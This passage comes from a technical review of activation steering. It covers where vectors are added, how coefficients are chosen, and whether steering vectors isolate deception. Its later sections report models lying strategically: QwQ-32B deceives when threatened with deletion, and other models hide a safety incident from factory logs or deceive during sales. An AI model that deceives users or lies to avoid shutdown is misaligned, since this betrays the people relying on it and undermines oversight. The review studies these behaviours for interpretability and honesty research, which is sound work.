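| Good instructions, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |

Steering all tokens had a much larger effect on honesty than steering only the response, but it lowered coherence by two points. The harmful instruction was in the prompt, so this test favours steering the prompt. If the model deceives without being told to, steering only the response may lose less of the effect.

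Steering the whole response is sometimes excessive. In one test of the last-layer vectors from *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, starting the answer with the word the vector promotes worked better than adding the vector throughout, possibly because the vector also disturbed later reasoning steps.

### Steering selected attention heads

The attention part of each layer has several heads, which process the text in parallel and add their outputs together. A researcher can steer a few heads instead of the whole residual stream. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this protects coherence in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

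The researchers computed mean-difference vectors for six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a defeatist character. None isolates deception, although the prompts for the evil persona mention it. They first steered the residual stream during the response, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers for the trait and for coherence. A factually wrong answer could still count as fully coherent.

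Strong steering damaged coherence in both models, but at different rates for different personas. These scores are for single example answers from Qwen, which already had instructions to play the persona:

| Coefficient | Humorous | Coherence | Defeatist | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1 | 91.2 | 45.6 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 | 90.1 | 58.8 |
| 2 | 68.8 | 2.2 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
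| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

The humorous answer was supposed to explain recycling, but by a coefficient of 2 it was mostly repetitions of "like" and "totally" and was no longer very funny.

Izawa and colleagues found that coherence fell earlier and more steeply when they added a persona's vector to amplify it than when they subtracted the vector to suppress it. This held for all six personas in both models. They attribute the difference to how unusual the resulting text is. Suppressing a persona moves the model towards its ordinary, neutral answers, while amplifying one pushes it towards text it rarely produces.

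Standard benchmarks did not predict this loss. Scores on MMLU changed by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the writing had become incoherent. Scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell only modestly, and only after coherence had collapsed. In Qwen, perplexity worsened about equally in both directions, so it did not distinguish amplifying from suppressing. In Llama, perplexity tracked the loss of coherence more closely, but not exactly.

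The honesty experiment on Llama-3.3-70B had almost the opposite result. Fixed steering lowered MMLU by about 13 points, while coherence stayed at 89. This may be because the researchers steered every token, including those of the exam questions, whereas Izawa and colleagues steered only the response. The models and traits also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the difference.

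To find the heads responsible for a persona, Izawa and colleagues worked in four steps:

1. They computed persona vectors at the input and output of every attention and MLP part, and compared their directions across layers. In the residual stream, the direction changed abruptly after the attention part of layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, then stayed nearly constant.
2. They steered the output of each part separately. Only these attention layers strongly increased the traits, except that hallucination in Qwen responded best at layer 19.
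3. They split the attention output into its heads and measured how much each head contributed to the persona vector. The same three heads in each model ranked highest across the personas.
4. They set the outputs of high-ranking heads to zero while the model had instructions to play a persona. The trait scores dropped sharply, but coherence and MMLU did not. Removing random heads had no such effect.

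They then compared five places to steer. Their measure was the average trait score that each could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. Two of the results for amplifying a trait show how much the benefit varied:

| Where the vector is added | Humorous, Qwen | Hallucinating, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | 17.8 | 26.4 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 56.3 |
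| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 36.3 |
| Three selected heads | 60.7 | 38.5 |
| Selected heads plus opposing heads | 41.1 | 25.9 |

Steering the three heads worked best in 11 of 12 cases for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama, counting both amplification and suppression. The Llama exceptions all involved amplifying evil, sycophancy or hallucination, where steering the residual stream after attention worked better. For these harmful personas, residual-stream steering sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less.

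Izawa and colleagues argue that the residual stream mixes information from every earlier layer, so a vector computed there includes information unrelated to the persona. The heads may also have done better partly because a given coefficient has a weaker effect on three heads than on the whole stream. The coefficients they tested therefore changed the steering strength in smaller steps, which made it easier to find a strong setting just above the coherence threshold.

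In two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the persona-related heads were spread over several layers, and the direction did not settle at any single layer. Researchers steering larger models may therefore need to sweep both layers and heads.

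## Choosing the coefficient

A coefficient is hard to interpret without the length of the steering vector and the typical length of the activations it is added to. Activation lengths vary between models, layers and tokens, so researchers have to measure them before comparing coefficients or searching for a good one.

### Units

Suppose a typical activation at the chosen layer has length 100, and the steering vector has length 8 and is perpendicular to it. With α = 5:

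- The push has length 5 × 8 = 40.
- The activation turns by arctan(40/100), or about 22 degrees.
- Its new length is √(100² + 40²), or about 108.

If the activation had length 20 instead, the same push would turn it by 63 degrees and more than double its length. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports a relative strength, η:

η = |α| × length of the vector / typical activation length

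In the first example η is 0.4, and in the second it is 2.

Papers scale steering vectors differently, so the same coefficient can produce pushes of different sizes. *Steering Awareness* (2025) leaves each mean-difference vector at its original length. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) rescales each vector to the length of the average activation at its layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* gives the vector length 1 and multiplies it by the length of each token's own activation, so α = 0.4 always means a push of 40% of that activation's length. It tests values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For the vector in the example, α = 1 would be a push of 8% under the first convention and about 100% under the other two.

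Activation lengths also differ greatly between models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured average lengths of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. They steered with directions of length 1, using coefficients of up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively. A coefficient of 10 is 29% of the average activation length in the Llama model but only 0.6% in the Qwen model. The largest of the three models has the shortest activations, although *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) states that activations get longer as models get larger. Activation length therefore needs to be measured in each model rather than inferred from model size.

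The average activation length also depends on which tokens are measured. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's figure of 1,577 for Qwen is an average over the prompt tokens, including the chat template's formatting tokens. Tokens that the model generated averaged only about 840. A steering vector scaled to a length of 1,000 is shorter than the first average but longer than the second, so researchers should measure the tokens they are going to steer.

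Even with a relative coefficient, steering both turns the activation towards the vector and changes its length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separates these effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity worked about as well when every activation was rescaled to length 1, while probes given only the length did little better than guessing. These concepts therefore seem to be encoded mainly in the activation's direction.

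The activation's length still affected output quality. Aparin and Gaintseva turned each activation until its cosine similarity with the steering vector was 0.7, which is a turn of about 44 degrees from a perpendicular start. Making the turned activation 20% longer, rather than keeping its original length, reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed concept scores by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Two interventions can therefore have nearly the same effect on the concept but damage the output by different amounts, which a single coefficient doesn't show.

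### A simplified model of steering strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived how a model's output changes as the coefficient increases. A full transformer is too complicated for this, so they analysed a much simpler model under four assumptions:

- No layers come after the steered activation. The model multiplies it by the output weights to get a logit for each token.
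- The model has learned the next-token probabilities in its training data perfectly.
- Each concept is a separate set of tokens, and each context (the text so far) contains tokens from only one concept.
- A token has one probability after contexts from its own concept and a lower one after all other contexts.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that the third assumption is unrealistic, since abstract concepts rarely match fixed sets of words. For deception, the theory describes how steering makes words associated with lying more likely, which is different from making a model lie.

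The steering vector in this theory is a mean difference. Each token has a log-odds, M, which is its average log-probability after the positive contexts minus its average log-probability after the negative ones. A token with M = 1 is typically about 2.7 times as probable after positive contexts as after negative ones. Adding α times the vector to the activation adds αM to the token's logit, apart from a constant that all tokens share. The model turns logits into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum, so if p is the token's unsteered probability:

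steered probability = p × exp(αM) / sum of p × exp(αM) over all tokens

Suppose a researcher steers a model towards joy, and the text so far is "After the meeting I felt". To keep the arithmetic short, the model knows only three possible next words. "Glad" has a probability of 0.10 and M = 1, "ecstatic" has 0.01 and M = 2, and "tired" has 0.89 and M = −1. The formula gives:

| α | "glad" | "ecstatic" | "tired" | Both joy words | Increase in cross-entropy |
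|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.12 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 6.64 |

### Why most words rise and then fall

Steering towards joy makes the joy word "glad" more likely at first, but less likely beyond a certain point. A token gains probability only while its log-odds is above the average for all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. In the example, this average starts at −0.77 because "tired" dominates, and it rises as steering shifts probability towards the joy words. At α ≈ 1.7 the average passes 1, the log-odds of "glad", and the probability of "glad" peaks at 0.54. "Ecstatic" keeps gaining probability because the average can never pass its log-odds, which is the highest. "Tired" has the lowest log-odds and loses probability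 from the start.

A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and nearly all of them lie between the two extremes. According to the theory, the probability of each of these tokens rises to a peak and then falls as the coefficient increases. Tokens outside the steered concept peak at a lower coefficient than tokens inside it, and some peak at a negative coefficient, so any positive steering makes them less likely.

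Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that a middle range of coefficients is useful, where the concept's words have become more likely relative to other words but no single word dominates. In the example, this range is around α = 2. At α = 4, the model would produce "ecstatic" 84% of the time, and if the same happened at every step, the text would be mostly that word. The peaks come at different coefficients in different contexts, which is an argument for varying the coefficient by prompt or by token.

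### The S-curve

The total probability of the joy words never falls. It goes from 0.11 to 0.51, 0.91, 0.99 and almost 1, which is the upper part of an S-curve. If F is the concept's total probability, its rate of growth is:

F × (1 − F) × gap

The gap is the average log-odds of tokens inside the concept minus the average for tokens outside it. F grows slowly near 0, because there is little probability to multiply, and near 1, because there is little left to gain.

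A rare concept therefore needs a larger coefficient. With a constant gap of 2, a concept that starts at 10% reaches 50% at α ≈ 1.1, one that starts at 1% does so at α ≈ 2.3, and one that starts at 0.1% does so at α ≈ 3.5. If a well-trained assistant seldom deceives anyone, steering it towards deception may require a coefficient large enough to damage the text.

### The cost in cross-entropy

Cross-entropy measures how badly the steered model predicts ordinary text. For small coefficients, the theory gives:

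increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ × (variance of M) × α²

The variance measures how much the log-odds differ between tokens, weighted by their unsteered probabilities and averaged over contexts. For the single context in the example, it is about 0.44. The increase is then about 0.002 at α = 0.1 and 0.009 at α = 0.2, so doubling a small coefficient roughly quadruples it. A variance can't be negative, so steering in either direction makes the predictions worse. This follows partly from the assumption of perfect training, since any change to a perfect predictor makes it worse.

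The formula is accurate only near α = 0. At α = 1, it gives 0.22, while the true increase in the example is 0.37. The table also shows that oversteering raises cross-entropy while barely strengthening the intended effect. Raising α from 1 to 2 increases the probability of the joy words by 40 percentage points and cross-entropy by 1.5, while raising it from 3 to 4 increases their probability by less than one point and cross-entropy by 2.5.

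### Very large coefficients

In the simplified model, cross-entropy keeps rising as α grows. Real transformers behave differently because they normalise activations, rescaling them to a standard size before each layer and before the output. Each layer's update therefore stays bounded even as the added vector grows with α.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as α grows very large, the logits approach those the steering vector would produce by itself. For example, if an activation has length 100 and a perpendicular steering vector has length 8, adding the vector with α = 1,000 gives a sum that points within one degree of the vector, and almost nothing of the prompt remains. The model assigns the same next-token probabilities whatever the user has asked, and cross-entropy levels off. Much smaller coefficients can push activations off-manifold, outside the region they occupy on ordinary text.

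### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B. The 12 concepts included joy, evil, mathematics and lying. For each concept, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 positive texts. In the main experiments, the negative texts were 500 samples that the steered model wrote from an empty prompt. The researchers then added the mean difference to every token of the prompt at one layer.

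The predictions about individual words held up well in middle and late layers. Most of the tokens that were most likely at α = 200 had risen and then fallen in probability as α increased to that value, while a few had kept rising. These tokens usually suited the concept, such as "horrifying", "destruction" and "murderous" for evil. However, the words that came to dominate were generally those with the most extreme log-odds only when the researchers steered the last layer, the case most like the simplified model.

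The cross-entropy prediction also held. In all the models, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose as α moved away from 0 in either direction, then levelled off at large coefficients. Scores on the MMLU benchmark fell as the coefficient for steering towards evil increased.

The S-curve was less reliable. To measure it, they sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every coefficient, and a judge model decided whether the concept was present. The curves had the predicted shape more often than not, with several kinds of exception:

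- Steering early layers gave erratic curves and often promoted words unrelated to the concept.
- Llama 2 followed the predictions less consistently than the other models.
- Harder concepts such as lying gave less clean curves than easy ones such as joy.
- At some settings, the most likely token was a full stop or a dash, and the text degenerated without expressing the concept.
- Some curves rose, dipped and rose again. In Gemma 3 1B steered towards evil, the early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted as evil. A stricter prompt for the judge removed most of it.

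The exception for lying is especially relevant to deception. At α = 200, the likely words for lying included "absurd", "ridiculous", "thieves" and "truth". The instructions for the positive texts called for clearly false statements, such as impossible facts, so the vector may represent absurdity as much as deceit.

The judge's instructions also made an S-curve more likely. The judge had to count any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so a text that repeated "happiness" fifty times would count as joyful. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20 and found a different shape. The expression of most traits rose, peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell steadily towards zero. Only a minority of traits, mostly style and formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

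These two results probably don't conflict. The probability of a concept's words can keep growing after the answers stop expressing the concept meaningfully. Deception needs a whole answer that misleads someone, so its score is more likely to rise and then fall than to level off.

Where an S-curve fits, it can be described by its threshold, the coefficient at which the probability reaches one half, and its steepness. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), a study of how models represent short and long time horizons, reports both. In its experiments, strong enough steering always brought the probability close to 1, and only the threshold and steepness differed. The probability was measured with a probe on the last layer, so the curves don't show how steering affected the quality of the text.

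### A two-step search

Taimeskhanov and colleagues turn their results into a way of choosing the coefficient:

1. Find the largest coefficient at which the output hasn't yet clearly degenerated. The signs of degeneration are that a few tokens take nearly all the probability, or that the output hardly depends on the prompt.
2. Between zero and that limit, choose the coefficient with the highest concept score among those that stay within a quality budget, such as a maximum increase in cross-entropy.

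To find a rough upper limit with little compute, a researcher can first give the model a dozen unrelated prompts and repeat them, doubling the coefficient each time, until the answers begin to resemble each other. Scoring by a judge model, which takes more compute, is then needed only below that limit.

Skipping the first step is risky when the concept score comes from logits or answer letters. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of the prompts didn't respond to ordinary steering strengths. A coefficient of 8 almost always shifted the logit difference, so a search based only on that measure would have chosen it, even though the completions were often incoherent or off topic.

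Common detectors can also put the limit too high. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that detectors based on loops and text length flagged no degeneration in some settings where word variety had dropped to a third of its normal level. They recommend measuring variety directly.

The search should also cover a wide range of coefficients, from low to high. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) steered two models towards broad mathematical concepts as they continued texts about narrower ones. The measured presence of the broad concept didn't change until the coefficient reached 0.10–0.15 in a model with 32 billion parameters and 0.24–0.36 in one with 7 billion. A researcher who tested coefficients only up to 0.2 would have concluded that steering didn't work on the smaller model.

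In the invented results for a deception vector in the section on measurement, the selected coefficient depends on how much coherence the researcher requires. The first step rules out α = 4, where the answers were mostly repetition. If the researcher requires a coherence of at least 85 out of 100, the second step selects α = 1, with a deception score of 22. If 75 is enough, it selects α = 2, with a score of 58. The researcher could then test values between 1 and 2.

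### Setting the quality budget

Capping cross-entropy is a convenient way to choose the coefficient because it requires no judge, and there is some evidence that cross-entropy tracks quality. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, strong steering of Qwen3.6-27B with a fixed coefficient raised cross-entropy and lowered judged coherence. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* uses a related limit, which allows steered text to be at most 0.2 per token harder for the unsteered model to predict. Like perplexity, such a limit can miss repetition.

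A benchmark budget avoids this problem but has others, as Raj's experiments show. Raj steered four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal, for a total of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. After choosing a layer for each behaviour, Raj tested coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. A coefficient was acceptable only if the drop in accuracy stayed within the budget on each of three benchmarks (MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag), even at the pessimistic end of a 95% confidence interval. Raj picked the acceptable coefficient with the largest effect on behaviour and then tested it on new questions without further adjustment.

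| Allowed loss of accuracy | Combinations with a non-zero coefficient | Still met both requirements on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 percentage points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

With a budget of 1 point, the best acceptable choice was usually not to steer. Where Raj did steer, the change in behaviour held up in 23 of 24 cases, and most failures came from the benchmarks. Some of these failures may be false alarms, because a confidence interval based on about 1,500 questions can exceed a 1-point limit by chance. Increasing the budget from 1 to 3 points made far more combinations usable, but increasing it from 3 to 5 added few.

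Across the selected coefficients, steering changed the probability of the intended answer by 12 percentage points on average. Random vectors of equal length had almost no effect, so the change was not due to the length of the steering vectors.

But the budget protected only the abilities that Raj had measured. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10 percentage points with the coefficients chosen under the 3-point budget. Raj used only 64 of these problems, so the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 combinations. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and rose more where the relative strength η was higher.

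Raj compared open-ended answers in groups of three, with negative steering, no steering and positive steering, and had to discard 12 of 288 groups, all from Llama 3.1, because at least one answer hadn't ended after 4,096 tokens. A coefficient can therefore stay within a benchmark budget and still be above the limit that the first step of the search is supposed to find, so that step should use open-ended answers.

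A limit on quality loss is necessary because steering may reduce quality at any strength. When *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks, general performance fell rapidly and steadily as the strength increased, starting while the steering effect was still weak. Under the α² formula, very weak steering should cause almost no loss. The experiment changed the attention queries instead of the residual stream, so the losses from residual-stream steering may not be exactly the same.

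### Seven sweeps on one task

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) shows how the best coefficient depends on both the target and the budget. Llama-3.1-8B wrote one question about a debate topic, such as compulsory voting. The prompt didn't specify the type of question, and steering was meant to produce one of seven types, such as questions about causes, evidence or alternatives. A judge model classified the questions on 200 topics and scored their fluency and format from 0 to 5. Morise built the vectors from sparse autoencoder features, not mean differences, but added them to the residual stream in the same way.

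As the coefficient increased, the share of questions of the intended type rose for all seven targets. The format score stayed high for most targets at first, then fell at larger coefficients. It began to fall earlier for questions about causes and evidence. Morise suggests that the model seldom generates these questions without steering and therefore needs a larger push away from its normal output. This fits the theory's prediction that rare concepts need stronger steering, but Morise didn't test the explanation.

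The quality budget affected some targets much more than others. For questions about causes, the highest share in the sweep fell from about 70% to 44% when Morise required an average format score of at least 4.5. For questions about consequences, the model still reached 97% under the same requirement. With a single coefficient for all seven types, Morise would have steered some too weakly or damaged others.

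Morise repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-9B, testing coefficients from −180 to 300 in steps of 30. These can't be compared with the Llama coefficients, because the two autoencoders use different scales. The best results with a format score of at least 4.9 were:

| Type of question | Steering at layer 20 | Steering at layer 31 | Prompt asking for the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 79% | 80% | 97.5% |
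| Causes | 95% | 100% | 94% |
| Scope | 64% | 92.5% | 25.5% |
| Consequences | 95.5% | 96% | 100% |
| Implementation | 99.5% | 100% | 75% |
| Evidence | 76% | 99.5% | 91% |
| Alternatives | 96.5% | 94% | 91% |

Under this strict requirement, the choice of layer made little difference for most types but a large difference for scope and evidence. A researcher who had swept the coefficient only at layer 20 might have blamed the vector, rather than the layer, for the poor results on those two types.

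These percentages are probably a little too high. Morise reports the best result over all coefficients and two versions of each vector, and used the same 200 topics to select it and to score it. On new questions in Raj's experiments, effects on behaviour barely shrank, but coefficients often failed the quality requirement. If the same is true here, the percentages in the table would mostly hold on new topics, but some of the format scores might fall below 4.9.

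## Testing whether a vector isolates deception

With a suitable layer and coefficient, a steering vector can raise a model's deception score while the text stays readable. But the vector may encode something that usually accompanies deception, such as false statements, playing a villain or obeying an order to lie. To find out, researchers have to test it in situations where deception and these other things don't occur together.

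### What deception has to be separated from

Suppose the last train leaves at eight and the station clerk from earlier sections says that it leaves at nine. The clerk could have several reasons:

- The clerk has misread the timetable. The statement is false, but it is an honest mistake.
- The clerk is rehearsing a play. The clerk knows that the line is false, and so does everyone listening.
- A manager has ordered the clerk to say nine. This deceives the traveller, but the clerk may only be obeying.
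- A hotel pays the clerk for stranded travellers, and the clerk decides to lie.

A vector for deception should affect the cases in which a clerk misleads a traveller, whether for the manager or for the hotel, but not the mistake or the play. A vector that encoded falsehood would affect all of these cases, and one that encoded obedience would affect only the case with the manager.

The text of an answer isn't always enough to distinguish deception from a mistake. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) initially defined deceptive output as output that misrepresents reality, appears strategically misleading and lacks transparency. A judge model can apply that definition to an answer, but it can't determine from the answer what the model that wrote it believed.

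*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. One prompt elicits the model's belief, and another pressures it to say something else. The model counts as dishonest if it contradicts its stated belief. Most leading models of the time did well on truthfulness benchmarks but often lied under pressure.

It is harder to establish what a model believes when researchers have trained it to lie. *Did you lie?*, a post on work at the UK AI Security Institute, points out that a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. The post examined seven families of trained models and found only limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. The paper of the same name, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, concludes that this makes many earlier results on lie detection hard to interpret. Several steering experiments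 avoid the problem by stating the true fact in the prompt, so the model has it available when it answers.

Tests also have to distinguish deceptive text from text that is only related to deception. *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* reports that a probe responded far less to ordinary answers unrelated to deception. The researchers took this as a sign that the probe may partly detect text related to deception, whether or not it deceives anyone.

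### What a vector would have to do

If a vector isolates deception, it should meet three requirements:

1. It changes deception that nobody ordered. A vector built from orders to lie should also work on a model that lies because of an incentive.
2. It has a larger effect than random vectors of equal length, since any push can disturb an answer.
3. It changes little else. Answers should stay coherent and benchmark scores stable. The model should make no more honest mistakes than before, and it should still write fiction and follow harmless orders.

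A vector that fails any of these tests encodes something other than deception, or deception plus something else. Even one that passes all of them could contain a confound they missed.

### Ordered and spontaneous deception in the same model

In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham tested the first requirement directly on Llama-3.1-70B. Every system prompt gave the model a role and a fact, and the user asked about that fact. In one instructed scenario, the model managed delivery vehicles, and a delivery marked as completed had needed remote human help. The prompt told the model either to answer honestly, to fabricate (state something false), or to omit (leave out relevant information).

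In the spontaneous scenarios, the model had an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. In one, it compiled safety logs for a factory where a failed machine guard had led to an injury. Reporting the incident would bring heavy fines and a stop-work order. A judge model classified each answer as honest, fabricating or omitting.

Luikham computed a separate mean-difference vector for each setting and each type of deception. At layer 35, with activations taken from the response, the instructed and spontaneous vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Unrelated directions would have a similarity of about 0.01, so the vectors overlap far more than chance would explain, but they still point about 60 degrees apart.

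For steering, vectors from the last token of the prompt worked better. Luikham added them to every token in layers 19 to 32. These are the deception scores on the spontaneous scenarios, out of 100, with a coefficient of 1 or −1 and the range over six random vectors:

| | Fabrication | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.2 | 49.7 |
| Instructed vector added | 84.8 | 75.5 |
| Spontaneous vector added | 45.9 | 87.8 |
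| Random vectors added | 3.9–7.3 | 37.1–51.7 |
| Instructed vector subtracted | 1.3 | 17.4 |
| Spontaneous vector subtracted | 3.6 | 14.0 |
| Random vectors subtracted | 4.1–10.5 | 44.7–59.9 |

The instructed vector had a much larger effect on fabrication than the spontaneous vector, even though nobody had told the model to deceive in these scenarios. But the spontaneous vector changed omission more in both directions. When the model was told to answer honestly, the two vectors raised omission to nearly the same level (82.1 and 80.9).

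The unsteered model rarely fabricated in the spontaneous scenarios, which left little room to measure a reduction. Luikham therefore tested only the scenarios where it had fabricated and counted how many answers became honest. Subtracting the instructed vector made 97% of the answers honest, compared with 86% for the spontaneous vector and an average of 35% for random vectors. The sample was small (the percentages would fit 28 and 25 out of 29 scenarios), but both vectors had a much larger effect than the random ones.

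The last prompt token gave the best steering vectors but was a poor place to detect deception. In spontaneous scenarios, a probe trained and tested on the responses classified 93% correctly, counting honest and deceptive answers equally. The same kind of probe reached only 53% at the last prompt token, compared with 50% for guessing.

This complicates the evidence for a shared direction. The similarities of 0.52 and 0.44 are for the response vectors, which generally steered less well. For the last prompt token, the similarity between the instructed and spontaneous vectors was only 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission, so two nearly unrelated directions could both change deception. However, Luikham measured these similarities at layer 35 but steered at layers 19 to 32, where the vectors may have been more similar.

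Coefficients above 1 damaged output quality. The unsteered model had a perplexity of 4.8 on Wikipedia text. The last-prompt-token vectors raised it to between 7.3 and 9.1 at a coefficient of 1 and to between 13 and 18 at 1.5, while random vectors raised it only to about 6 at 1.5. Raising the spontaneous fabrication vector's coefficient from 1 to 1.5 lowered coherence from 93 to 68 and also weakened the intended effect, with the fabrication score falling from 45.9 to 29.0. These coherence scores may be too high, because the judge gave damaged answers about 50 out of 100 on average, while a human rater gave them 24.

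These vectors meet the first two requirements in this model. They meet the third only partly, since perplexity rose by at least half at the strength that worked best, and Luikham didn't test unrelated tasks. The scenarios also have a confound. The prompt always states the truth, so the vector could encode contradicting or withholding what the prompt contains, rather than an intention to mislead. Asking the steered model for a story that departs from the facts in its prompt would help to separate the two.

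### Steering a model that reasons aloud

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can examine that as well as its answer. *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (Wang, Zhang and Sun, 2025) studies QwQ-32B, which reasons before it replies. The paper's definition of strategic deception excludes honest mistakes, because an answer counts only if the model acknowledges the truth in its reasoning and chooses a falsehood to serve a goal.

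In the first experiment, the prompt gave the model a fact and the user asked a yes-or-no question about it. A threatening version of the prompt told the model that it would be deleted if it revealed the truth and would keep running if it lied. Under threat, the model lied at least 60% of the time in every category of fact. The researchers computed a vector from 400 statements by applying PCA to the differences between the threatening prompt and a neutral one. The vector detected deception with 89% accuracy.

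They then added the vector to layers 39 to 55 while the model answered under a third prompt stating that it could always choose to lie or be honest. The share of lies rose from 0% to 40%, and 8% of responses broke the rules for the answer.

In one transcript, the steered model was asked whether Nestlé has its headquarters in Mexico. Its reasoning correctly placed them in Switzerland, then concluded, "The user wants me to lie", and the model answered yes. The false answer came from interpreting the question as a request to lie, not from a factual error. In other cases, the reasoning settled on an honest answer, but the final answer was still a lie.

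The second experiment gave the model a role and a secret, such as a prison guard who smuggles contraband. The vector came from the difference between prompts that demanded honesty and prompts that allowed lying. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, scored how deceptive the answers were, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.70 when the prompt allowed lying. Steering towards honesty lowered it to 0.59, and steering away from honesty raised it to 0.83. Demanding honesty in the prompt, without steering, lowered it more than the vector did, to 0.53.

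These results are weak evidence that either vector isolates deception. The test prompts mention lying as an option, so the results don't show that the vectors affect deception the prompt doesn't suggest. In the first experiment, the vector may also represent the threat of deletion. The main results don't include random vectors as a control. This matters especially for yes-or-no questions, because a vector that only disrupted the model would produce wrong answers about half the time.

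### Lies, mistakes and sales talk

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) looked for a difference between lies and hallucinations, which are false statements a model makes while trying to answer correctly. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B.

To find where a model computes a lie, Huan and colleagues switched off parts of it while it answered prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" Layers 10 to 15 mattered most. The middle layers already predicted "Sydney" and "Melbourne" at the chat template's formatting tokens, which come just before the answer. This may help explain why Luikham got the best steering vectors from the end of the prompt, although Huan and colleagues used a much smaller model and instructed it to lie.

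They computed a vector for each of these layers by applying PCA to 200 pairs of prompts, one asking for a lie and the other for the truth. When the prompt ordered the model to lie, steering towards honesty raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%. Steering in the opposite direction reduced it to 0%. Steering towards honesty also lowered the model's MMLU score from 61.3% to 59.7%, and steering towards lying at half that strength lowered it to 57.1%.

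Huan and colleagues also plotted the activations for true answers, hallucinations and lies. Hallucinations were generally closer to true answers than lies were, and steering moved the activations for lies towards those for true answers. If the model represented only whether a statement was false, lies and hallucinations should have grouped together. But only the lies came from prompts that asked for lies, so the separation could reflect the difference in prompts.

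A sales test comes closer to measuring deception that the model wasn't told to commit. The model spent three rounds selling a product with known flaws to another model, and a judge scored its honesty and its success. Steering towards honesty reduced sales, but by less than a prompt change that made the model equally honest. A vector built from instructions to lie therefore also affected lies told to meet a sales target. The main results again include no comparison with random vectors, so the second requirement remains untested. The small change in MMLU score supports the third.

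### An honesty vector in four other settings

In the widest test of transfer, Herbster and colleagues built a vector for honesty and used it in settings unlike the training data (*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*).

The training data consisted of 50 scenarios in which the model has to report its own failure. In one, the model has missed a serious security flaw while reviewing code, and the affected user asks about the review. The prompts come in pairs that differ only in the last instruction, which tells the model either to admit the failure or to deflect the question. The model wrote its own answers, and an answer that left out the failure counted as dishonest. Both prompts in a pair describe the same role and the same failure, so neither can explain the difference between the activations, but the last instruction could.

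In the layer sweep described earlier, steering Llama-3.3-70B at layer 26 raised honesty from 24 to 75 out of 100, even though the model had been told to deflect. To check the judge, the researchers compared the steered answers with those the model gave when told to be honest. The two were most similar in meaning when the steering was at layers 23 to 26. Steering also worked on Qwen3.6-27B, but the best layer was different. At layer 32 of 64, it raised honesty from 31 to 80.

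For the four new settings, Herbster and colleagues mostly used selective rules that steer a token only if its activation lies on the dishonest side of a probe's boundary. One rule moves it to a fixed target, and the other mirrors it across the boundary. The results on Llama-3.3-70B were:

| Test | Unsteered | Target rule | Mirror rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK: honest answers | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
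| Among Us: games won by the crew | 49% | 95% | 80% |
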